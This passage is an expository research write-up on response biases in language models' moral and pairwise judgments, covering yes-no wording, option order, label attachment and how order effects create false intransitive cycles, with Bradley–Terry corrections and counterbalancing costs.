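A "yes" to "Do you approve?" is an affirmative verdict, a particular word and, in most prompts, the first option, so any of these could be responsible when flipping the question changes the answer. Huang (2026) set out to separate these possible causes in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*.

Huang used 20 dilemmas, nearly all word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials, on matters such as assisted dying, redistribution and killing a few people to save many. In each, one option breaks a moral rule for the greater good and the other keeps it. Ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered under various reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations and 1,353,104 answers. Two dilemmas about veterinary care triggered refusals in some models, so the main results use the other 18.

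For comparison, Huang also had each model rate the two courses separately on numerical scales. The questions varied the scale, the wording and which end meant "acceptable". The difference between the two average ratings gives the model's stance, from −1 (entirely for keeping the rule) to 1 (entirely for breaking it). The ratings were fairly steady, with a spread in stance of 0.10 to 0.21 between equivalent questions.

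#### Splitting the contrast

The main experiment varied one word in the question, "approve" or "oppose", and the order of the answer options, "yes or no" or "no or yes". Suppose a model answers "yes" 30% of the time both when asked whether it approves of breaking the rule and when asked whether it opposes doing so. Its endorsement rate is 0.3 on the first question and 0.7 on the second, where "no" counts as endorsement. The difference, 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, measures the model's bias toward "no". The sum minus one, 0.3 + 0.7 − 1 = 0, estimates its stance, which here is neutral.

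Huang calculated this difference, $d$, once with "yes" first and once with "no" first. A pull toward the first option favors "yes" in one order and "no" in the other, so it changes sign. A pull toward a word keeps its sign. Half the difference and half the sum therefore separate the two exactly:

$$b_{\text{position}} = \frac{d_{\text{yes first}} - d_{\text{no first}}}{2}, \qquad b_{\text{word}} = \frac{d_{\text{yes first}} + d_{\text{no first}}}{2}$$

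Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest contrast of any configuration, −0.91 with "yes" first. Of this, −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from the last position, which implies a contrast of −0.49 with "no" first. A researcher who used only the usual order, with "yes" first, would have overstated the pull toward the word "no", though the word did account for most of the contrast.

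#### Taking away "yes" and "no"

The word term still mixes two things, because "yes" is both a word and an affirmative verdict. Huang separated them by using neutral labels. The prompts asked either whether the model approved of the act or whether it opposed it, and told it to answer "A" for yes and "B" for no, or the reverse. Varying the verb, the meaning of the letters and their printed order independently gives eight arrangements. Huang uses "verdict attachment" for any tendency to affirm what the question proposes that remains once these factors are balanced.

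Sonnet 4.5 had almost none, at 0.04. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning switched off, was nearly the opposite case.

| | Contrast with "yes" first | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | about −0.05 | 0.42 |

On the ordinary yes-or-no test, Luna looks like one of the most coherent models. But with letters as labels, its published components imply that it affirmed approving of the act 57% of the time and opposing it 85% of the time, which adds up to 142%. The attachment also appeared with numerals, plus and minus signs and other labels, and at every reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4-mini showed it to a lesser degree.

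Huang concludes that an ordinary audit can pass exactly the models with the largest hidden bias. This conclusion depends on how one explains the near-zero word term. If Luna has a general tendency to affirm, a pull toward the word "no" must almost cancel it when the answers are real words. Alternatively, translating a verdict into a code such as "A for yes" may produce some of the attachment. Trying more codes can't rule this out, because every code requires translation.

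The Sonnet 4.5 figures also need some caution. Many of its answers didn't fit the required format, so fewer than half of the planned comparisons had complete sets of answers, and only 11 dilemmas contributed to its verdict score. The broader finding doesn't depend on one model, since every configuration had at least one bias whose 95% interval excluded zero. This was still true of 20 of the 23 configurations after correcting for the number of tests within each one and leaving out components of 0.05 or less.

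### Why close calls suffer most

Like position and label, polarity mattered most in close calls. Huang found that a model's answers to the two questions usually matched when its stance was firm, and separated when its ratings put the two courses close together. A logistic curve describes the pattern:

$$p_{\pm} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the stance from the ratings, $m$ is the shift due to the wording, and $s$ controls how gradually the answers change with the stance. The sign is plus when the wording favors endorsing the act and minus when it favors not endorsing it.

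With $m = 0.2$ and $s = 0.2$, a model at an exact tie endorses the act 73% of the time under one wording and 27% under the other. With a stance of 0.8, the rates are 99% and 95%.

A small average bias can therefore come from a robust model or from easy questions. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning showed little bias from the answer words even though 17 of the 18 dilemmas were near ties for it, which is fairly good evidence that the words had little influence. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small average bias, but only three dilemmas were close for it, and the fitted curve suggests that its firm answers on the others masked opposing biases from word and position.

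Huang tested the formula by predicting the results for ten new dilemmas on Claude Haiku 4.5 before looking at its yes-or-no answers. The formula predicted a word bias of −0.44 and a position bias of −0.37, and the observed values were −0.49 and −0.32. Predictions for single dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39, and reusing the old average would have predicted the position bias better. So the formula explains why close comparisons are fragile, but it isn't precise enough to correct the verdict on any one of them.

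### What reasoning changes

Reasoning before the answer often reduced the largest biases. Sonnet 4.5's contrast moved 0.70 closer to zero, and Haiku 4.5's and Claude Opus 5's moved by about 0.3. But reasoning didn't affect every component equally. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the maximum setting shrank the position bias from −0.13 to −0.02 and left the word bias in place. (Huang collected the maximum-setting answers about two weeks after the others, so some of the change could reflect the passage of time.)

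For GPT-5.6-Luna, the ordinary contrast stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at every reasoning setting, while verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.32 and then 0.22. Anyone who looked only at the contrast would have concluded that reasoning had no effect. GPT-5.4-mini's contrast worsened from 0.01 without reasoning to 0.19 at low effort, then improved to 0.11 at high effort.

A reasoning setting doesn't ensure that a model reasons. At low effort, Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning in 99.1% of its answers and Luna produced none in 60.5%. Comparisons between "reasoning" and "non-reasoning" models can mean very little unless researchers check how much the models reasoned.

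### Answers in the model's own words

Researchers can drop the answer code if it causes trouble. Huang also showed models a dilemma and had them say in their own words what they would do, without letters or "yes" or "no". A second model then recorded which course of action each answer chose, or that it chose neither.

Of 23,035 answers from 21 configurations, 97.5% made a clear choice according to two separate judge models. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored, and all their disagreements were about whether an answer had made a choice. Changing the order of the judges' options didn't reverse any choice, and Huang's blind reading of 120 difficult cases mostly matched the judges'.

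The resulting stances correlated with the numerical ratings at a median of 0.87. The yes-or-no answers did just as well once Huang combined both polarities so that the pulls canceled. This suggests that balanced forced choices can recover much the same broad pattern as ratings and free text, which is useful for ranking wrongs. However, with a correlation of 0.87 over 18 dilemmas, the methods could still order closely ranked items differently. All three methods also used the same fixed stories, so none of them would reveal whether a story's wording favored one course of action.

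### Are approving and opposing really opposites?

Huang's calculations assume that "approve" and "oppose" are complements, so that a coherent model says yes to exactly one. But a neutral model might truthfully answer "no" to both questions every time, which would give a contrast of −1, the same as an extreme bias toward the word "no". Sonnet 4.5's contrast of −0.91 is close to that.

Huang offers three reasons to doubt this explanation. The first is that models nearly always committed to a course in free text. This is weak evidence, because the free-text prompt told them they had to decide, and a person can decide what to do in a terrible situation without approving or opposing it. The second, a comparison between models, is stronger. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini were both close to a tie on nearly all the dilemmas, yet their word biases were −0.70 and −0.03, so closeness alone doesn't produce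 a double "no". The third, the effect of changing the labels, is the most persuasive. A neutral model should decline both to approve and to oppose whether it answers in words or letters, but the pull toward "no" collapsed when arbitrary labels replaced the words.

The assumption is a bigger problem for verdict attachment. Huang repeated the experiment on three configurations with fully recast questions in the style of Cheung and colleagues, where one question asks about one course and the other about its alternative. GPT-5.6-Luna's verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.13 with the labels "A" and "B", from 0.39 to 0.13 with plus and minus, and from 0.38 to 0.07 with "1" and "2". None of the new values was clearly different from zero. A pull of −0.29 toward the word "no" also appeared, where there had been almost none. In Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, the recast questions made the pull toward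 "no" even stronger.

When Huang sent Luna identical prompts again 3 to 14 days later, 85.6% of the answers matched. Luna's average stance on those prompts hardly moved, so drift over time is unlikely to explain a fall of about 0.3. Luna's bias seems largely specific to the choice between "approve" and "oppose", so it shouldn't be described as a general tendency to say yes.

None of this applies directly to "Which is worse?" and "Which is better?", which are true converses. The answer names an act instead of affirming or denying something, so a model with a strong tendency to say "no" doesn't have that option. Position, label and the way the model handles the comparative word can still affect the choice.

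### An act that wins both questions

The psychologist Eldar Shafir argued in a 1993 paper, *Choosing versus rejecting*, that the same option can be a person's sensible answer to both comparative questions. In one problem, people decided a custody case. One parent was average in every respect. The other had a very close relationship with the child and a good income, but traveled a lot for work and had minor health problems. When asked which parent should get custody, 64% picked the second parent, and when asked which should be denied custody, 55% picked that same parent.

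Shafir's explanation was that people look for reasons that fit the task, so they look for advantages when choosing a parent and drawbacks when rejecting one. The second parent has more of both. Many Labs 2, a large replication project from 2018, did not reproduce the finding, so it is less secure than it once seemed. But a language model might still follow the same logic, which doesn't depend on how common the pattern is in people.

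In many moral comparisons, one act has both a stronger good side and a stronger bad side than the other. Suppose a nurse steals medicine for a patient who can't afford it, and a driver stops for a minute in a loading bay to drop off a friend. Say the theft gets 3 points for its good side and 3 for its bad side, and the parking gets 1 point for each. If "better" makes the good side count double, the theft scores 2 × 3 − 3 = 3 and the parking 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, so the theft is better. If "worse" makes the bad side count double, the theft's badness is 2 × 3 − 3 = 3 and the parking's is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, so the theft is also worse.

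This explains the contradiction but doesn't remove it. If both questions are about the acts as a whole, the theft can't be both better and worse than the parking, however good the reasons for each answer. If "better" refers to motive and "worse" refers to harm, the answers are compatible, but they belong to two rankings that a researcher shouldn't merge.

With equal weights, the theft and the parking both score zero, so Shafir's explanation also predicts the most trouble at close calls. Huang's finding about ties therefore doesn't distinguish it from a bias in the wording, but other evidence can. If an act's mixture of good and bad causes the surplus, the surplus should stay with that act when its line or label changes, and it should be small for acts with little good in them, such as running over the squirrel. Shafir's explanation can't account for a pull that follows the last option or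 the word "no" across dilemmas, as Sonnet 4.5's did. It also can't explain why some models struggled to name the smaller of two cities, since population has no good and bad sides.

Shafir's explanation seems to fit GPT-5.6-Luna's letter answers better, but not its answers in words. A model might approve of saving lives and also oppose the killing that this requires, but it should then say "yes" to both questions in either format. When Luna answered in words, its rates of "yes" to the two questions added up to almost exactly 100%.

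A model could give one consistent ranking of the theft, the parking and a third act when asked which is worse, and a different consistent ranking when asked which is better. If a researcher asks "worse" for some pairs and "better" for the rest, the combined verdicts can form a cycle that doesn't appear in the answers to either question alone.

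## How these biases turn a consistent ranking into a cycle

A bias toward whichever act comes first can by itself make a model's verdicts form a cycle, even if the model has one fixed ranking and gets the same question every time.

### A home advantage for the first act

The first act in a prompt is in much the same position as a sports team playing at home, which wins more often than its strength alone would predict. In 1977, Davidson and Beaver added a term for this to the Bradley–Terry model. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the guide to a software package for fitting such models, describes it as an order or "home advantage" effect. For two acts in a prompt, the log-odds of choosing the first are

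$$\log\frac{P(\text{first})}{P(\text{second})} = \theta_{\text{first}} - \theta_{\text{second}} + d$$

As before, $\theta$ is an act's wrongness score. The letter $d$ now stands for the order term, which is positive if the model leans toward the first act and negative if it leans toward the second. If two acts are equally wrong and $d$ is 1, the model picks the first 73% of the time.

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, fitted this term to comparisons in which language models judged chatbots' answers. They estimated it at −0.165, so the second of two equally good answers would win 54% of the time. The printed 95% interval, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero, but the plus sign is probably a misprint, because the estimate is at the middle of the interval only if the upper end is −0.076. The term also varied between judges, with a standard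 deviation of 0.337, about twice the size of the average estimate, so some judges probably favored the first answer.

### One ranking, two lists

Suppose a model gives the late return a score of 0, the card cheating 0.6 and the squirrel 1.2, so it ranks the squirrel worst and the late return least bad. It also has an order term of 1. The researcher asks about each pair once, always presenting the options in the order late return, cheating, squirrel.

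- Late return against cheating: 0 − 0.6 + 1 = 0.4, so the model picks the late return as worse 60% of the time.
- Cheating against squirrel: 0.6 − 1.2 + 1 = 0.4, so it picks the cheating 60% of the time.
- Late return against squirrel: 0 − 1.2 + 1 = −0.2, so it picks the squirrel 55% of the time.

The majority verdicts form a cycle even though the scores rank the options consistently and the bias is the same in every comparison. The bias is strong enough to reverse the two close comparisons but not the one between the highest- and lowest-scoring options.

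If the researcher turns the list around, the cycle disappears. The table shows how often the model picks the act with the higher score.

| Pair | Milder act first | More serious act first | No order term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating over late return | 40% | 83% | 65% |
| Squirrel over cheating | 40% | 83% | 65% |
| Squirrel over late return | 55% | 90% | 77% |
| Majority verdicts | Cycle | Correct ranking | Correct ranking |

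The reversed list gives the right ranking but makes the model look much more decisive than it is. Two researchers using opposite list orders could therefore ask the same model the same question about the same acts, and one would conclude that the model is incoherent while the other would conclude that it has a firm moral hierarchy.

More bias doesn't always mean more cycles. With the milder acts first, the verdicts depend on the size of $d$ as follows.

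| Order term | Late return over cheating | Cheating over squirrel | Late return over squirrel | Majority verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 43% | 43% | 29% | Correct ranking |
| 1.0 | 60% | 60% | 45% | Cycle |
| 1.5 | 71% | 71% | 57% | Exactly reversed ranking |

A cycle appears only when $d$ is larger than both gaps between neighboring acts (0.6 here) and smaller than the gap between the extremes (1.2). Above 1.2, the late return beats everything and the squirrel loses to everything. Anyone who only counted cycles would think the model had become coherent again, when the order of the list was determining every comparison. Wasson and colleagues found near-reversals like this in some models' moral rankings when they swapped the acts in every pair.

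Strong stochastic transitivity detects the reversed ranking in this example because 57% is less than 71%. If the three acts were equally wrong, the model would pick the earlier act 82% of the time in every pair, and the test wouldn't detect the order bias because three equal rates satisfy it.

#### Telling a pull from noise

False cycles of this kind need acts with similar scores, but so do cycles from random error. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) shows that when items have evenly spaced Bradley–Terry scores and there is no order term, almost all cycles come from items close together in the ranking. A cycle across a wide gap would need a very unlikely upset. So a cluster of cycles among acts of similar wrongness doesn't show whether noise or the order of the acts caused them.

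The direction of the cycles is more informative. If the researcher uses one list and the model has a constant pull toward the first act, then in every false cycle the earliest act on the list must beat the middle one, the middle one must beat the last, and the last must beat the earliest. A cycle in the opposite direction would require the middle act to outscore the earliest by more than $d$, and the last to outscore the middle by more than $d$. The last act would then be more than $2d$ ahead of the earliest and couldn't lose to it. Random errors can produce cycles in either direction, so a researcher who finds both knows that a constant pull can't be the whole explanation.

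### Which act goes first?

In a single-order test, the researcher asks about each pair of acts only once, so they need a listing scheme, a rule that decides which act comes first. The simplest scheme is to follow one fixed list, as a computer program does if it loops through the acts in numerical order. The researcher can also toss a coin for each pair.

The squirrel, the cheating and the late return form three pairs, and each pair can be shown in two orders, which gives eight combinations. With an order term of 1, the squirrel always beats the late return, and in the other two pairs the act shown first wins. Two of the eight combinations give the correct ranking, two give a cycle, and four give a ranking with one pair reversed. Choosing each pair's order at random would therefore produce a cycle a quarter of the time, the same rate as a model that answers at random.

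The effect is easiest to see in a model that always picks the act listed first, regardless of its content. If such a model compares seven acts, there are 35 groups of three, or triads, each of which could form a cycle.

- With one fixed list, each act beats every act after it. The verdicts form a perfect ranking that simply copies the list.
- With a coin toss for each pair, the verdicts are random, although all of the randomness comes from the researcher. A quarter of the triads form cycles on average, which is 8.75 of the 35.
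- With a balanced schedule, each act comes first in three of its six pairs, like a team with equal numbers of home and away games. This always gives 14 cycles.

The last number comes from counting wins. A triad without a cycle has exactly one act that beats the other two. If an act has $w$ wins, it beats both of the others in $w(w-1)/2$ triads, so the number of cyclic triads is

$$c = \frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6} - \sum_i \frac{w_i(w_i-1)}{2}$$

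Under the balanced schedule, each of the seven acts has three wins, so $c$ is 35 − 7 × 3 = 14, the maximum for seven acts.

Researchers often turn the count of cyclic triads into a score with Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency, which *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) describes as the classical measure of departures from transitivity. The coefficient is 1 minus the ratio of the count to its largest possible value, so it runs from 0 to 1.

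| Listing scheme | Cyclic triads out of 35 | Coefficient of consistency |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed list | 0 | 1 |
| Coin toss for each pair | 8.75 on average | 0.375 on average |
| Balanced schedule | 14 | 0 |

The same model gets the best possible score, the worst possible score or the score of a random chooser, depending on a decision the researcher may not report.

The balanced schedule makes a model with no view about the seven acts look as inconsistent as possible, even though it may seem the fairest of the three. It is fair in one respect, since it gives every act the same number of wins, which is the right result for such a model. Designers of sports tournaments have long cared about fair schedules, and *Some problems in paired comparisons and goodness of fit for logistic regression* (1997), a thesis on the design of paired comparison experiments, reviews ways to arrange home and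 away games.

#### What the random baseline can show

A common way to judge a cycle count is to compare it with what random verdicts would produce, which depends heavily on the number of items. For seven items, the expected coefficient of consistency is 0.375, but *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) gives an expected value of only 0.1 for a random method with 30 items. A coefficient of 0.4 would therefore be close to chance for seven acts but well above it for 30.

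A model can beat the baseline without responding to the acts. One that always picked the first act from a fixed list would easily pass a significance test. A weaker order bias would also be enough if all seven acts were equally wrong. With an order term of 2.2, the model would choose the first act in each pair 90% of the time, which is enough to satisfy the strictest of Wasson and colleagues' three tests.

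A cycle rate that matches the baseline is also ambiguous. If the researcher tosses a coin to order each pair, a model that always picks the first act produces cycles as often as one that guesses at random, even though the first model's choices are fully predictable from the order.

Few models choose purely by an option's position, but some come close. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzed experiments in which language models chose between texts, some of them written by models. The order of the texts determined 8% to 84% of the choices, depending on the run, with a median of 40%.

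*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence that random ordering adds cycles. In the study, GPT-4-Turbo compared answers from three chatbots at a time. Cycles were more common in triads where the order of the answers had affected at least one comparison. Comparing each pair in both orders, instead of one random order, reduced cycles by 17% to 44%. GPT-4-Turbo is an old model and the task was judging chatbots' answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to moral questions in current models.

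Holding the order fixed makes its pull the same in every question, but the example with the late return shows that a constant pull can create a cycle by itself. Chawla and colleagues repeated their tests within each presentation order and still found violations of strong stochastic transitivity. They took this as evidence that order effects weren't the cause, but their test doesn't rule out a constant pull.

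#### Unequal schedules

Listing some options second more often than others can also distort the scores without causing any cycles. In the data that Katoch and colleagues analyzed, the chatbot claude-v1's answers were listed second much more often than first, while the reverse was true for llama-13b. Since the judges favored the second answer on average, this helped claude-v1 and hurt llama-13b, regardless of the quality of their answers.

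Katoch and colleagues corrected for the effect of order and for two other biases, toward longer answers and toward chatbots from the judge's own company. The corrected and uncorrected rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.80, so they ranked one in ten pairs of chatbots differently. The paper doesn't separate how much of the difference came from order. More comparisons under the same schedule would have made the scores more precise without removing the bias.

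### When the label causes the pull

In the usual layout, with "1" on the first line, the order term is the sum of the two pulls from the earlier formula, $p$ toward the first line and $\ell$ toward the label "1":

$$d = p + \ell$$

A model with no position bias and a pull of 1 toward the label "1" would therefore produce the same cycle among the late return, the cheating and the squirrel, with the same percentages.

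If the two pulls cancel, as in the earlier example with $p$ at −1 and $\ell$ at 1, every list gives the correct ranking. But if the researcher prints "2" above "1" in every prompt, the order term becomes $p - \ell = -2$, and the model leans strongly toward the last line. With the squirrel first on the list and the late return last, it would rank the late return worst and the squirrel least bad.

If each act keeps one letter throughout the test, a pull toward one letter can change the ranking but can't create a cycle, because each act still has a single score. Say the late return is always "A", the cheating "B" and the squirrel "C", and the model has a pull of 1.5 toward "A". The late return's score rises from 0 to 1.5, passing the squirrel's 1.2, so the model ranks the late return worst, followed by the squirrel and the cheating. Swapping the lines wouldn't reveal the mistake, since the letter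 moves with the act.

Chawla and colleagues avoided this by labeling the items at random. A random label can still change the answer to a single question, but it doesn't favor the same act every time.

### Mixing "worse" and "better"

Mixing questions can also create a cycle, even when position and label have no influence. Suppose the model is more likely to pick some acts, whatever the question asks, because their descriptions are more vivid. Vividness here can include a striking detail, a longer description or anything else that has this effect.

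When the question is "Which is worse?", wrongness and vividness both count toward picking an act, so the model picks the act with the higher sum. When the question is "Which is better?", vividness still counts toward picking an act but wrongness counts against it, so the model picks the act with the higher vividness minus wrongness. Here are three acts with invented numbers.

| Act | Wrongness | Vividness | Score for "worse" | Score for "better" |
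|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smashing a child's snowman while the child watches | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Shouting at a cashier | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| Claiming a false expense on a tax form | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | −1.2 |

If the researcher asks only which act is worse, the model ranks the snowman worst, then the shouting, then the tax claim. Asking only which is better reverses the ranking, with the snowman best and the tax claim worst, which agrees with the wrongness scores. Both sets of verdicts are transitive.

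Now suppose that the researcher tries to balance the two questions by asking which act is worse for some pairs and which is better for the rest. The model answers that smashing the snowman is worse than shouting at the cashier, and that shouting at the cashier is worse than the tax claim. For the last pair, the researcher asks whether smashing the snowman or the tax claim is better, and the model picks smashing the snowman. The researcher records the tax claim as worse than smashing the snowman, which completes a cycle.

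If the differences between these scores are log-odds, the three majorities are 60%, 60% and 77%. The 77% majority is large enough that a researcher couldn't easily dismiss the cycle as a near tie.

There are eight ways to assign the two questions to the three pairs. Because the questions give opposite verdicts on every pair, these assignments produce all eight possible patterns, which are the six rankings and the two cycles. The researcher's choice of questions could therefore make this model appear to hold any ranking.

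Reversing the order of the acts wouldn't remove the cycle, because an act is equally vivid in either position. Asking both questions about every pair would work better. Between the snowman and the shouting, the log-odds of choosing the snowman are 0.4 for "worse" and 0.6 for "better". Subtracting the second from the first and halving the result gives −0.1, which is the difference in wrongness. This works only if vividness has the same weight under both questions, which may not be true of a real model.

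### High transitivity with unstable answers

A slot preference can produce an orderly ranking, so a model might score high on transitivity even when its answers are very unstable. Liu and colleagues measured both transitivity and stability in *Aligning with Logic*, using models current in 2024. In three non-moral tasks, the models compared summaries of a text for coherence, compared documents for relevance to a query, and decided which of two events happened later.

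The researchers gave each model three scores. For transitivity, they drew random sets of five items and counted how many contained no cycle. They also counted how often the verdict on a pair stayed the same when the items swapped places, and how often it reversed, as it should, when the question changed from "better" to "worse" or from "more" to "less". The table compares three of their results with two artificial choosers.

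| | Sets of five without a cycle | Same verdict after a swap | Opposite verdict for the opposite question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 11.7% | 50% | 50% |
| Always the first item, one fixed list | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, summaries | 95.1% | 59.9% | 51.2% |
| Phi-3-mini, documents | 92.5% | 55.5% | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek-chat-v2, documents | 95.1% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-chat-v2 had the same transitivity score on these tasks, but Mistral changed its verdict on 40% of pairs when the order changed, and DeepSeek on 13%. Phi-3-mini usually picked the same document when asked which was more relevant and when asked which was less relevant. Someone who saw only the transitivity scores would think all three models had clear and stable views.

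In their published procedure for the transitivity score, Liu and colleagues go through the items by number and ask about each pair once, with the lower-numbered item first. A preference for one slot looks most like a ranking under this fixed order. An appendix adds that they asked about every pair in both orders and with both questions, which leaves some doubt about which answers went into the score.

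The two orders probably didn't go into the same graph as separate verdicts, because every pair that changed with the order would then have counted as a contradiction. A set of five has ten pairs. With 59.9% of pairs stable, all ten would be stable in only about 0.6% of sets if pairs were independent, so Mistral could hardly have reached 95.1%. Averaging the two orders first could have produced a high score, but the procedure doesn't include that step.

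A rough calculation suggests that the fixed list could have cut the share of cyclic triads by more than two thirds. Suppose a model always gives its more probable answer, the items' scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the order term is 0.225 on the same scale. Order then decides 40% of pairs, as it did for Mistral. If the list order is unrelated to the scores, 1.8% of triads form a cycle. A set of five items contains ten triads, so at least 82% of sets have no cycle. Randomizing the order within each pair separately would raise the share of cyclic triads to 5.9%, without any change in the model.

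This doesn't prove that Mistral's score was an artifact. Even with the coin toss, most triads in this calculation would be transitive, because the model responds to the items when their scores are far apart. Mistral's score probably combines a real ranking of the clearer cases with the order of the list in the closer ones.

The effect of asking for step-by-step reasoning fits this account. Mistral's transitivity on summaries fell from 95.1% to 64.7%, while its consistency after a swap rose from 59.9% to 65.3%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning introduced different standards in different comparisons. It may also have weakened a slot preference that had kept a false ranking transitive. Xu and colleagues also found that reasoning reduced position bias and increased cycles, but they averaged over both option orders, so the loss of a false ranking is a less likely explanation for their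 result.

More recent models can also combine a strong order bias with highly transitive choices. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had models choose between investment portfolios with different returns and risks. They also checked whether models gave equal probability to two labels for the same portfolio. Identical options have no difference in score, so only the order term remains. On an index where 1 means equal treatment, Qwen 3 (14B) scored 0.0009 and Gemma 4 (31B) scored 0.0000. Their transitivity scores were 0.983 and 0.968, out of a maximum of 1.

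These two models very strongly favored one slot or label, but this apparently mattered little when the portfolios clearly differed. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings were fairly stable and that the instability became visible only when the models were nearly indifferent between portfolios.

### Can a researcher correct for the order afterward?

If a constant pull causes the false cycles, one could try to estimate $d$ from the existing answers and subtract it. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) suggests a method of this kind, which estimates the pull from the average probability that the model gives to the first option and so avoids asking every question twice.

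The shortcut works only if the order of the list is unrelated to the scores. In the example with the late return, the cheating and the squirrel, the first act wins 55% of the time on average when the milder acts come first, which gives an estimate of 0.2. With the list reversed, it wins 85% of the time, which gives 1.8. The true value is 1 in both cases. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which tested models on comparisons from political science, also warns that an uneven split between the slots in a single-order test may mean either that the model has a position bias or that the stronger items happened to come first more often.

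That paper also gives a reason to doubt that one value of $d$ can describe every question. In one of its studies, the model favored the second statement by 3.6 percentage points, and in another the average lean was almost zero. Yet reversing the order changed 8.8% of verdicts in the first study and 8.5% in the second. Chance can't explain most of these changes, because repeating identical questions changed the winner only 1.4% of the time. As with Seo's image judge, the pull must have changed direction from one pair to another.

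A full Bradley–Terry fit is better than the shortcut because it estimates the scores and the order term together. With three acts on a fixed list, the answer is exact. Write $L_{12}$ for the log-odds that the first act on the list beats the second, and so on. Then

$$d = L_{12} + L_{23} - L_{13}$$

In the example, this is 0.4 + 0.4 − (−0.2) = 1, the correct value. Subtracting 1 from each of the three log-odds recovers the original gaps and returns the squirrel to first place.

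But the correction assumes that a ranking exists. A second model with no position bias might judge the late return worse than the cheating 60% of the time, the cheating worse than the squirrel 60% of the time, and the squirrel worse than the late return 55% of the time. This is the only real cycle in this section, but in a single-order test the model's answers would be identical to the first model's. The formula would again give an order term of 1 and a ranking with the squirrel at the top, so the results would not show the cycle.

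Using more acts makes this kind of mistake easier to notice. With seven acts, the formula has to fit 21 log-odds using six score gaps and one order term, so a poor fit would be a warning. But a good fit wouldn't prove that the pull was real. To tell the two models apart, the researcher has to swap the order of the acts and ask again. The first model would then pick the cheating over the late return 83% of the time, while the second would still pick the late return 60% of the time.

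## Asking in both orders: what averaging removes and what it leaves

To deal with a model's bias toward the option in one position, researchers can randomize the order of each pair, ask about each pair in both orders and average the two choice probabilities, ask in both orders and keep only the pairs for which the model chooses the same option both times, or fit a term for the effect of order and subtract it. These methods require different amounts of querying and can give different rankings for the same model.

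### What each remedy costs

Seven acts form 21 pairs, so asking about each pair once takes 21 calls to the model. Counterbalancing multiplies that number because it presents each comparison equally often in every arrangement of a feature that shouldn't matter.

| Design | Versions of each question | Calls for seven acts |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for each pair | 1 | 21 |
| Order term fitted to a single order | 1 | 21 |
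| Both orders, averaged | 2 | 42 |
| Both orders, keeping only pairs that agree | 2 | 42 |
| Both orders and both ways of assigning the labels | 4 | 84 |
| Order, labels and polarity all crossed | 8 | 168 |

A researcher who reads first-token probabilities needs only one call per version. With ten sampled replies per version, the full crossing takes 1,680 calls. Pairwise tests take many calls even without counterbalancing. *JEV versus LLMs* reports that scaling a set of texts by paired comparisons takes about 20 times as many calls as rating each text once.

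With only two options, asking in every order just doubles the number of calls. Didenko and colleagues note that rotating $k$ options through every slot multiplies the calls by $k$, while printing them in every possible order multiplies the calls by $k!$. Four options would therefore take 4 or 24 times as many calls, depending on the method.

On a fixed budget, asking in both orders is usually better than collecting more replies in the same order, which can't remove the order bias. Didenko and colleagues cite a comparison at equal cost in which swapping positions brought modest gains. GPT-4 agreed with human judges 60.9% of the time when the whole budget went on repeated answers, and 62.5% when part of it went on swapping positions. For ChatGPT, the figures were 55.6% and 58.7%.

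A researcher who samples ten replies for each pair can balance the two orders by asking five times in each. Tossing a coin for each reply, instead of once for each pair, also mixes the orders, but ten tosses split evenly only about a quarter of the time, and an uneven split adds noise to the average.

### One model, four results

This example uses the same model, with wrongness scores of 0 for the late return, 0.6 for the cheating and 1.2 for the squirrel, and a pull of 1 toward the first act. The table shows how often the model picks the act with the higher score.

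| Pair | More serious act first | Milder act first | Average | No pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating over late return | 83% | 40% | 62% | 65% |
| Squirrel over cheating | 83% | 40% | 62% | 65% |
| Squirrel over late return | 90% | 55% | 73% | 77% |

Averaging gives the correct ranking, while a coin toss for each pair would produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

If the researcher keeps only the pairs that get the same verdict in both orders, just the squirrel against the late return remains, because changing the order reverses the other two verdicts. This shows that the model judges running over the squirrel to be worse than coming home late, but not how it ranks the cheating. The method can't create a false cycle here, since a verdict survives only if the gap in scores is larger than the pull. But it discards the close comparisons, where any real inconsistency would probably appear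 too, so the remaining verdicts may look more consistent than the model's judgments are.

Fitting an order term recovers the scores exactly, as before, but only because the pull is the same in every pair. Asking in both orders makes this assumption easier to test because, with seven acts, it leaves 35 numbers to check the fit against, compared with 14 in a single-order test.

### Why the average finds the right winner

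To see why the ranking in the example was correct, let $g$ be act A's score minus act B's, and let $d$ be the model's pull toward the act on the first line, which is equally strong in both orders. The model picks A with probability $\sigma(g+d)$ when A comes first and $\sigma(g-d)$ when A comes second.

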